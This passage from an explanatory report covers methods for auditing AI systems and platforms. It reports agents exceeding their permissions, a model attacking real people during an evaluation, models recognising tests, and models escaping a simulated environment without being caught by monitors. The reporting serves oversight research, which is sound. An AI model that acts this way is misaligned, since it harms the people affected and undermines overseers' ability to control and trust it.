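These estimates measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many people may have been distressed before they opened the app, and some may have felt better after using it.

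Companies can also look for failures that no user has reported. OpenAI describes using models to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, so it may miss people who are more careful about privacy.

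### A failure rate beside a prevalence figure

It is tempting to multiply the 53% failure rate from the persona test by OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages. The formula itself is correct:

share of messages that get a harmful reply = share that show the sign × share of those that get a harmful reply

OpenAI's 0.05% means about 500 messages in every million. The number of harmful replies then depends on the failure rate.

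| Assumed failure rate | Source of the rate | Harmful replies per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | The persona test's prompts | 265 |
| 9% | OpenAI's own difficult test cases | 45 |
| 1% | Invented for comparison | 5 |

None of these failure rates comes from real suicidal messages. The persona test also covered drugs and eating disorders, and its researchers kept pressing after the chatbots refused. The 9% comes from an OpenAI test in which the updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of cases. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its models did not yet handle ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average use. The two tests also define failure differently.

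Readers also cannot work out the failure rate from the prevalence figure. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT could be answering nearly all of them well or nearly all of them badly. OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory replies in this area had fallen by an estimated 65%, but did not give the rate before or after, so the rate could have fallen, for example, from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

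To combine the two kinds of evidence, a researcher would need a random sample of real messages that show the sign, and the replies to them. It would also help to know how many such messages each person sends. If 1% of replies are harmful and the replies are independent, someone who sends 100 such messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Replies within a conversation are unlikely to be independent, however, and failure can become more common as a conversation gets longer, as it did in the replayed conversations.

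### Public chats as a substitute for private ones

Outsiders can try to estimate real failure rates from conversations that users have agreed to make public. WildChat contains a million such conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. Another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll published the study on OpenAI's research blog and used the company's internal data to compare the results with failure rates in its private traffic.

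On average, the predictions for three of the models were wrong by a factor of about three. Across all five, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. If the predicted rate is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, the actual rate could therefore be from about 1 to 110. The predictions are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to check whether a company has met a precise limit. For six kinds of failure linked to AI agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

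The comparison's error rates do not account for kinds of harm that the grading system fails to detect. The same system graded the public and the private conversations, so such harm would be missing from both, and the two harm rates could agree while both were too low. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, so they can reveal little about harm that builds up slowly. People who knew that others would read their chats may also have avoided sensitive subjects.

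Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from several companies. Their ranking ordered 53 of 55 pairs of models the same way as a ranking from Petri, the testing tool used in the study with 30 simulated users. This suggests that choosing between real and invented conversations matters less for ranking models than for estimating rates. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may mainly reflect common failures, such as made-up facts, in which case a high rank would be weak evidence that a model responds well to someone in crisis.

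### Grok's images, counted and tested

In early 2026, outsiders used both methods on the same product. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people with its AI chatbot, Grok, including to remove their clothes. According to The Independent, X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3.0 million.

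The sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives 23,338 images of minors, which corresponds to about 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any errors in judging age or content.

The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The gap between this figure and the campaign group's 65% is far too large to be sampling error. The newspaper was deliberately conservative and counted only images of women, while the campaign group also counted those of men and children. The Decoder gives the newspaper's period as nine days instead of 11. The two estimates therefore agree better than they first appear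 to, and both show a very large problem.

The group did not examine the original photos or the users' prompts, and did not determine whether the people shown had consented. Its sample also contains only images that Grok made and posted, so it cannot show how often Grok refused.

After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to make sexualised images of people, in some cases stating that the person had not consented (*Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in one round and 29 of 43 (67%) in another. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

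The lower figure in the later round is weak evidence of improvement. Even if all the prompts were independent and equally difficult, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The 65% is a share of the images Grok posted, while the 82% is a share of the requests reporters made. If Grok had refused half of all requests from real users, the 65% would not show it.

The two methods were more useful together. The sample of posts showed the scale of the problem, which 98 test requests could not. Only the test could show that Grok would make a sexualised image even after a user said that the person had not consented. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, the chatbot still made these images when asked, although Grok's public account had stopped producing the same flood of them. Anyone who sampled only public posts at that point might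 have concluded that the limits had worked.

### Incidents that companies disclose

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, often with little supervision. Public chat collections contain few records of agents at work, so outsiders rely heavily on the incidents that companies choose to publish. OpenAI had published 19 by mid-October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

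As passive evidence, these reports establish that such behaviour happens, but the number 19 says little about how often. As with the EU's database of moderation decisions, the count depends on more than the behaviour itself:

published incidents = incidents × share the company detects × share it publishes

Detection can be slow. The four incidents that OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but the company learned of three of them only in August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic, so the number of published incidents could rise even if agents behave better. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says such monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Monitoring may also become harder. Fortune (2026) reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model reveals substantially less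 about possible misbehaviour.

Publication is voluntary, and OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). OpenAI adopted a reporting framework after outsiders revealed an incident it had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers reconstructed deleted pages on a dormant German wiki and found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed this because the behaviour was similar to incidents it had already shared. Leaving out similar incidents may be reasonable when choosing examples for researchers, but it means the published list cannot be used to count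 incidents.

A single report can also cover many events. One OpenAI report describes 27 instances of a model in training leaving itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need the number of events and the number of tasks agents carried out. Even then, the rate might not apply to customers' use, because some incidents occurred while OpenAI was training or testing models.

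If outsiders had their own list of incidents, they could estimate the total from its overlap with the company's list. Suppose they independently found ten, and five of those were among the company's 19. This would suggest that the company had published about half of all incidents, so the total was about 38. But outsiders mostly find incidents that leave public traces, such as edits to a wiki. If the company is also more likely to detect or publish those, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

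Comparing companies by their published incidents would be misleading too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR included only incidents described in enough detail, so Anthropic's number may be larger simply because it published more detail. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

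*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident reports usually leave out sensitive records, such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. Without these records, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, followed hidden instructions on a web page, or knowingly ignored a restriction.

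## When the audited system behaves differently under test

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that Volkswagen's software used signs such as steering position, speed and engine running time to detect official tests, and ran the emissions controls in full only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

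Regulators had fixed almost every input to the laboratory test to make results comparable across cars, but this made the test easy to recognise. The road test was also an active audit, since the researchers chose the cars and the routes. It worked because the software could not distinguish it from ordinary driving. Passive monitoring could have used a roadside sensor to measure passing traffic.

A company could recognise an active audit of its online system and treat the auditor differently from ordinary users. Test accounts are new and often keep regular hours, paired applications are nearly identical, and a regulator's queries may come through an interface that the company built for audits. The different treatment can be unintentional, because a spam filter that restricts suspicious accounts also changes what test accounts see. When a company does it deliberately to make its system look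 fair, it is called fairwashing.

### Why one interface is not enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only the company's audit interface cannot detect a consistent set of falsified answers. They assume the company knows the auditor's questions and which fairness measure the auditor will calculate. The company answers honestly if its real system would pass, and otherwise looks for a different set of answers that would pass.

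For an audit to be able to find any company fair, some set of answers must pass it, and a company with an unfair system can return that set. It can also make the false answers consistent with one another, so that they look just like a fair system's. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can fake those answers too. In simulations by Goyal, Cen and Ho, auditing with access only to final decisions likewise did no better than guessing.

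Suppose a system accepts 50% of men and 12% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.24, far below the 0.8 that US employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb. If the company turns 32% of the women's rejections into acceptances on the audit interface, the women's rate there rises to about 40% and the ratio to 0.8, while real applicants still get the old decisions.

The proof assumes the auditor knows nothing else about the system. An auditor with independent records of some real decisions can compare them with the answers from the audit interface.

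### Checking the answers against what users see

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the audit interface with a source that the company does not control or cannot easily tailor to the auditor. Their main candidate is the ordinary user interface. The auditor measures fairness on the audit interface, then checks some of the answers against what users get. The company can fail either test, so the auditor can distinguish an unfair system from a dishonest audit interface.

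The two sources rarely match perfectly, even at an honest company. A hiring system's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public application form has only a name. In the paper's example, the auditor guesses gender from the last letter of the first name, which gives the right match 94.2% of the time. An honest company would therefore produce mismatches in 5.8% of checks, or about 7 in 127.

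If the company alters a share γ of the checked answers, the mismatch rate becomes

γ × 0.942 + (1 − γ) × 0.058

The first term covers altered answers that the auditor matches correctly, and the second covers unaltered answers that the auditor matches wrongly. With γ = 10%, the mismatch rate is 14.6%, or about 19 in 127 checks.

The auditor then needs a threshold number of mismatches that an honest company would seldom reach by chance. If the checks are independent, the number of mismatches follows a binomial distribution, and an honest company would produce 13 or more mismatches about 3% of the time.

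| Share of checked answers altered | Expected mismatches in 127 checks | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 3% |
| 5% | 13 | 54% |
| 10% | 19 | 94% |

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation in which a model predicted incomes from US census records. The simulated company turned 32% of women's rejections into acceptances. The auditor cross-checked 127 of 750 queries and detected the changes 70% of the time. In the formula above, that detection rate corresponds to altering about 6% of the checked answers. This is much lower than 32% because the company changed only women's rejections, which are a fraction of all answers.

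Detection reached 100% with about 340 cross-checks, but each query used for checking leaves one fewer for measuring fairness. Detection also depended on how the company cheated. When it changed the decisions only for the rejected women who had come closest to acceptance, 127 cross-checks caught it 37% of the time. A company trying to avoid detection would probably choose a method like this, so 37% is a better estimate than 70% of how often 127 cross-checks would catch it.

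The 94.2% accuracy is probably too optimistic as well. The researchers gave the people in the census data 20 popular French first names, such as Louise and Gabriel, and the last-letter rule is ambiguous for only two of them. The rule would classify men named Pierre, Philippe or Antoine as women. At 85% accuracy, an honest company would produce about 19 mismatches, and the chance of detecting 10% manipulation would fall from 94% to about 60%.

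The auditor has to measure the matching accuracy independently. If the company could persuade the auditor that matching was only 85% accurate when it was 94.2%, the 19 mismatches caused by manipulation would look like ordinary matching errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that controls this estimate can always hide its manipulation this way.

An auditor can't tell from a high number of mismatches why the sources disagree. The audit interface may run an older version of the model or have a fault, and research APIs leave out many posts under published rules. The method also fails if the company recognises the auditor on the user interface, though using records from real users largely avoids that problem.

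### Hiding the questions from the company

A company can also manipulate a public source if it knows what an auditor will look for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a searchable archive of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads it found. Regulators would then find fewer scam ads in their searches, which would make Meta's removal of scams look more widespread than it was.

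When the company knows the questions, hiding a small disparity takes very few false answers. The minimum number is

changed answers = excess gap × size of the smaller group in the audit

The excess gap is how far the difference in acceptance rates exceeds the permitted limit. If it is one percentage point and the audit covers 200 people from each group, the company needs to change only two of the 400 answers to bring the gap within the limit. The auditor can include "canaries", questions whose true answers the auditor knows from another source. Even if the company cannot identify them, an auditor using five canaries would catch at least one of the two changes only about 2.5% of the time.

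Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company does not learn which answers the auditor uses. The company and the auditor first agree on a large set of cases. The company records its decision on every case and commits to those decisions cryptographically, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves those decisions through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Retrieval took between about a thousandth of a second and four seconds, depending on the database's size.

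The company can no longer correct only the cases the auditor will see. To be fairly sure of passing, it has to alter answers across the whole set, and by more than the minimum in case the auditor's sample shows a larger gap. In tests on three datasets, this roughly doubled the chance of detection. For race in the COMPAS data, with 50 canaries, the chance rose from 68% to 90%. For language groups in a set of Twitter posts, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the posts.

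The doubling depends on how cautious the company is. In each test, the simulated company needed to hide half of its gap in an ordinary audit, but erased the whole gap in the oblivious audit to improve its chances of passing. A company that accepted about an even chance of failing would need to alter roughly the same share of answers in both audits. The paper's theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass reliably, not the smallest number that could work.

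Oblivious audits still need a second source, because the auditor must get the canaries' true answers from outside the audit interface. The agreed cases must also resemble the people the system actually judges, or the company could pass the audit while treating its users unfairly.

Choosing the wrong population can mislead an auditor even when the company is honest. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict income in California and audited it with data from other states. The true gap between men and women was 0.01, but the estimates were off by about 0.13 on average. They propose that the company release anonymised or synthetic records that preserve the relationships in its own data. This can correct the population, but the auditor again has to trust the company.

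An audit shared among several auditors can also be manipulated if one of them is working with the company and submits false answers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a defence against this. Cryptographic proofs that the auditors combined their results correctly would not detect the false answers.

### Models that are harder to audit

Even a company that answers every question honestly can switch after the audit to a less fair model that gives the same answers to the audit's questions, as in Yan and Zhang's example. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues calculated how much the fairness gap could vary among models that all give the audited answers in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024).

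The gap can be anywhere from −1, where only one group is accepted, to +1, where only the other is. If the company's type of model can fit any pattern of decisions, the range that remains after an audit is

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

Checking 10% of each group reduces the range only from 2 to 1.8. The formula depends on how many people the auditor checks in each group, not on which ones, so for such flexible models, no way of choosing questions protects against a later switch better than random sampling does.

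The 1.8 figure is a worst case, which assumes that the company deliberately designs the replacement model. A later audit with new questions would measure the new model. The result matters most when a company treats one successful audit as a lasting certificate.

Godinot and colleagues also tested four types of model with about 500 combinations of settings, auditing a random 10% of each dataset. On income records for more than 22,000 people, simple linear models left little room for a hidden change, while some tree-based models left room for a change of almost 2, the maximum possible. With records for only 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely enough to be hard to audit. The pattern was weaker on COMPAS, where none of the models could fit arbitrary decisions well. These models are all small by current standards, and larger neural networks are usually more flexible.

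### When the evidence from real use changes

Records of real use can also mislead if the company supplies incomplete data. In 2021, researchers learned that a dataset Facebook had prepared for academics left out about half of its US users, those without a clear political leaning. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error, which appears to have been accidental, by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published elsewhere.

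A temporary change to the platform can mislead researchers even when the data are complete. This is the issue in a dispute over experiments that academics and Meta ran around the 2020 US election. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change detectably. The results seemed to show that Facebook's ranking reduced misinformation.

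In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the same journal that, during the experiment, Meta had introduced emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. These measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed that the comparison group was using. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues stood by their study.

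Suppose that untrustworthy sources normally supply 4% of posts in both feeds, and that the emergency measures cut this to 3% in the ranked feed. An experiment run during those weeks would correctly find more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed. But the difference would come entirely from the temporary measures and would disappear when Meta withdrew them.

Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the system that users had at the time, but Bagchi and colleagues persuasively question whether the result applies to other periods. The lack of an effect on political attitudes is also less reassuring because the study partly compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one. Comparing the weeks before and after the changes would help, but the election also changed what people posted.

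Researchers who work with volunteers' data have the same problem, and may not know that the algorithm has changed. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite the 2020 study as an example of an algorithm changing without notice. A dated log of major changes would let researchers analyse each period separately, but they would have to trust the company to keep it honestly. Researchers could also detect a sudden change independently of the company by running a few test accounts that follow the same script throughout a study.

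### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model may notice that a test situation looks artificial, even if its developer has done nothing to mislead the auditor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

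A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

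Recognition could greatly reduce the value of a clean result. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails 5% of the time. If it recognises 96% of tests, the failure rate the auditor sees is

(1 − 0.96) × 5% = 0.2%

The auditor would then need about 1,500 tests, instead of 59, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This assumption is extreme because the 96% figure does not show that the model behaved any differently.

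Evidence that systems behave differently under test is mixed. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models on a task with and without a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

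An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a model that recognizes a test will always look safer.

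Bad behaviour in a test remains useful evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

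Auditors can check constructed tests against records of real use, just as they can check an audit interface against the user interface. Replaying real conversations, as the study of delusional chats did, also makes a test look less artificial. But monitors of AI agents can miss things too. In one of AISI's experiments, a monitor had access to a model's actions but not its written reasoning while the model tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither the 45% nor the 16% estimates how often customers' agents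 escape monitoring.

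## Legal and ethical limits on testing and on collecting user data

Active auditors mostly face platform terms of use that prohibit fake accounts and automated access, while passive researchers mostly face privacy law. Many passive researchers can also get data only if a company supplies it. The table lists the main obstacle for each method and the people whom the research may affect without their consent.

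| Method | Main legal or contractual obstacle | People who have not agreed to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Paired job applications | Site terms; fraud and identity law | Employers who read them; competing applicants |
| Test accounts | Terms against false identities and automation | Users who interact with the account |
| Scraping | Terms against automated collection; computer-crime and copyright law | Authors of the posts |
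| Browser extension | Platform terms; privacy law | Friends and strangers in the volunteer's feed |
| Exported personal data | Privacy law | People in the donor's messages and comments |
| Research API | The company's approval and contract | Authors of the posts |
| Inside access at an AI company | The company's approval; confidentiality terms | Customers whose conversations are in the records |

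### US computer-crime law

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or who exceed their authorised access. The Justice Department used to interpret this as making it a crime to break a website's terms of use. In June 2016, Christian Sandvig, other academics and a media organisation challenged that interpretation in court. Sandvig's 2014 paper had proposed auditing platforms with test accounts, and some of the plaintiffs wanted to create fictitious users on employment sites to test for discrimination.

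According to *Sandvig v. Barr*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the ACLU of DC, the judge ruled in March 2018 that the Act did not cover most of the planned research but did cover the fictitious accounts. He let the researchers continue to argue that this part of the law violated their freedom of speech. On 27 March 2020 he read the Act more narrowly, ruling that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under it. That made the research legal under the Act, so he dismissed the case as moot.

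The court had agreed with the researchers, but they had no order protecting them from prosecution, and other judges did not have to follow the ruling, so they appealed. The appeal ran from 28 May 2020 to 10 June 2021, according to the docket on the court-records site PacerMonitor. The researchers dropped it a week after the Supreme Court decided a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States*.

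Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court ruled in his case on 3 June 2021 that people exceed their authorised access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. People who use permitted access for a bad purpose do not exceed it.

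In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put information off limits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or whether a contract or policy can do so too. The ACLU of DC goes further than the Court when it describes the decision as confirming that the Act does not apply to people who violate a site's terms. A platform could still argue that its terms bar fake accounts from the whole site, though the decision makes that argument harder.

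In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites would not by itself justify federal charges. This reassures researchers who run paired tests, but a later administration could withdraw the policy, which does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

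### Contract, fraud and copyright

Breaking a platform's terms can still be a breach of contract. The consultancy DisputeSoft points out that the court in the 2020 *Sandvig* ruling said website owners could sue people who violated their terms. LinkedIn successfully sued hiQ, a company that scraped its users' profiles. An appeals court found in 2022 that scraping public pages probably did not violate the CFAA, but later that year a lower court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors used false identities. HiQ sold the data, so a court might award much less against a university team that caused no measurable loss.

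A platform can end a study without suing by closing the accounts used in it. States also have their own computer-crime laws, whose wording differs from the federal Act's.

Fraud law gets less attention than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a planned test of commercial age-verification systems in which participants would wear simple disguises and present various ID cards. The researchers designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, but found that giving the systems false information was a bigger legal problem than the CFAA, partly because the study involved government identity documents.

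Xiao and colleagues define deception in research as a false or misleading statement that a researcher, or a system the researcher controls, makes to another person or system to get information or access or to see how the target responds. Test accounts and invented job applicants fit this definition, but not everything that fits it is a crime. The federal wire fraud statute concerns schemes to obtain money or property, and a researcher counting videos isn't trying to obtain either. Older work on phishing research concluded that researchers are safe because they don't intend to profit from the deception, but Xiao and colleagues consider the question more complicated.

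The risk could grow as platforms check ages more strictly. An auditor can usually enter a false birth date without showing any document. If a platform requires an ID or a selfie, the auditor may need a forged ID or another person's face to run an account with a false age, and using a forged ID may itself be a crime.

Copyright law can also restrict audits. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted material. It has exemptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, and regulators have added a broader one for security research. None of these clearly covers a study of bias or harmful recommendations. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms of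 service and account bans. Researchers in the US would need a lawyer's advice before using a method like Kaplan and colleagues', which bypassed the encryption in TikTok's app, even if the study harmed nobody.

### Facebook and NYU's Ad Observatory

Passive studies can break a platform's terms too. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why each volunteer was targeted. Facebook's own ad archive did not give outsiders this targeting information. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, saying the extension broke its rules against automated collection.

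In August 2021 Facebook disabled the personal accounts of researchers on the project, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. They also lost access to the data channel for Facebook's ad archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The researchers said these people were all advertisers, whose names and ads were already public. The Commission then wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

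Facebook's general concern was reasonable, since a browser extension can read everything on the page, including posts by the volunteer's friends. But a company can check what an extension saves by reading its code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed Ad Observer's code and found that it did not collect friends' posts.

No court ruled on whether the extension was lawful. Facebook could stop much of the team's work without a court order by disabling accounts.

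### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over its scraping of tweets for reports on hate speech and misinformation. CCDH is the campaign group that later ran the ChatGPT persona tests and counted Grok's images. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024).

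California allows early dismissal of weak lawsuits that target speech on public issues. Goldman, in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, quotes the judge's finding that publications by the group X sued were "the only support" for X's claim of harm. X's terms banned scraping, but X wanted compensation for the effect of the reports, which the judge found it would probably not win through a contract claim.

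The ruling therefore doesn't give researchers a right to scrape. A platform could bring a stronger case if it showed that scraping had overloaded its servers or forced it to spend money on repairs. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* reports that Knight and other groups, in support of CCDH, argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages for reputational harm caused by criticism.

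X has appealed. It argues that it brought an ordinary contract claim for economic losses and that the judge wrongly treated it as a defamation claim, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that, at the hearing, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, and judges' questions do not always predict their decision.

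The Trump administration created a different risk with a US immigration policy that exposed noncitizen researchers, fact-checkers and trust-and-safety workers to visa denial, detention or deportation because of their work. A federal court temporarily blocked the policy on 14 July 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). Knight represents the researchers' coalition that brought the case. The policy could deter researchers from doing active or passive studies, even if they carefully follow a platform's terms.

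### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans if they follow certain rules. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to amend its terms so that journalists and researchers could use temporary research accounts and collect public data automatically, as long as they protected users' privacy. A company can adopt this kind of safe harbour without new legislation, but can also withdraw it.

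The 2023 version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US Senate bill that did not pass, would have given researchers and journalists legal protection when they collected data automatically, gathered data donated through browser extensions, or used research accounts. To qualify, they would have had to study a matter of public concern, take reasonable steps to protect privacy, and avoid seriously burdening the platform's systems.

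For AI systems, Longpre and colleagues (2024), cited by Xiao and colleagues, called for both technical access and legal protection. Both matter because a researcher who is protected from lawsuits still can't finish a test after losing the account used to run it.

Giving auditors special rights has precedent. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care. It treats access to information and legal immunity as privileges that an audit system can grant auditors, while also setting rules on their independence, qualifications and reporting.

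Any safe harbour has to define who qualifies. Spammers and competitors will claim to be researchers if anyone can, but a rule that covers only university researchers leaves out journalists and campaign groups, who have uncovered many of the harms described so far. A test based on conduct, such as whether people limit their traffic and have a plan for deleting personal data, seems better than one based on job title, although someone still has to check compliance.

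Platforms may ban the test accounts that researchers use. The simplest way to prevent this is to give the platform a list of the accounts, but a dishonest company could then show them a safer feed. Researchers could instead register the accounts with a regulator or university and disclose them after the study. The platform might still ban some as suspected bots during the study, but it would have to restore them and could not treat the researchers as fraudsters.

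### Access to platform data in the EU

Europe's main rule is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to very large platforms and search engines. Paragraph 12 requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is public on the service, so they can study systemic risks in the EU. Applicants can come from outside universities, including from nonprofit groups. Raji and colleagues criticised the Act in 2022 for giving access only to academics, and that criticism still applies to the separate route for non-public data.

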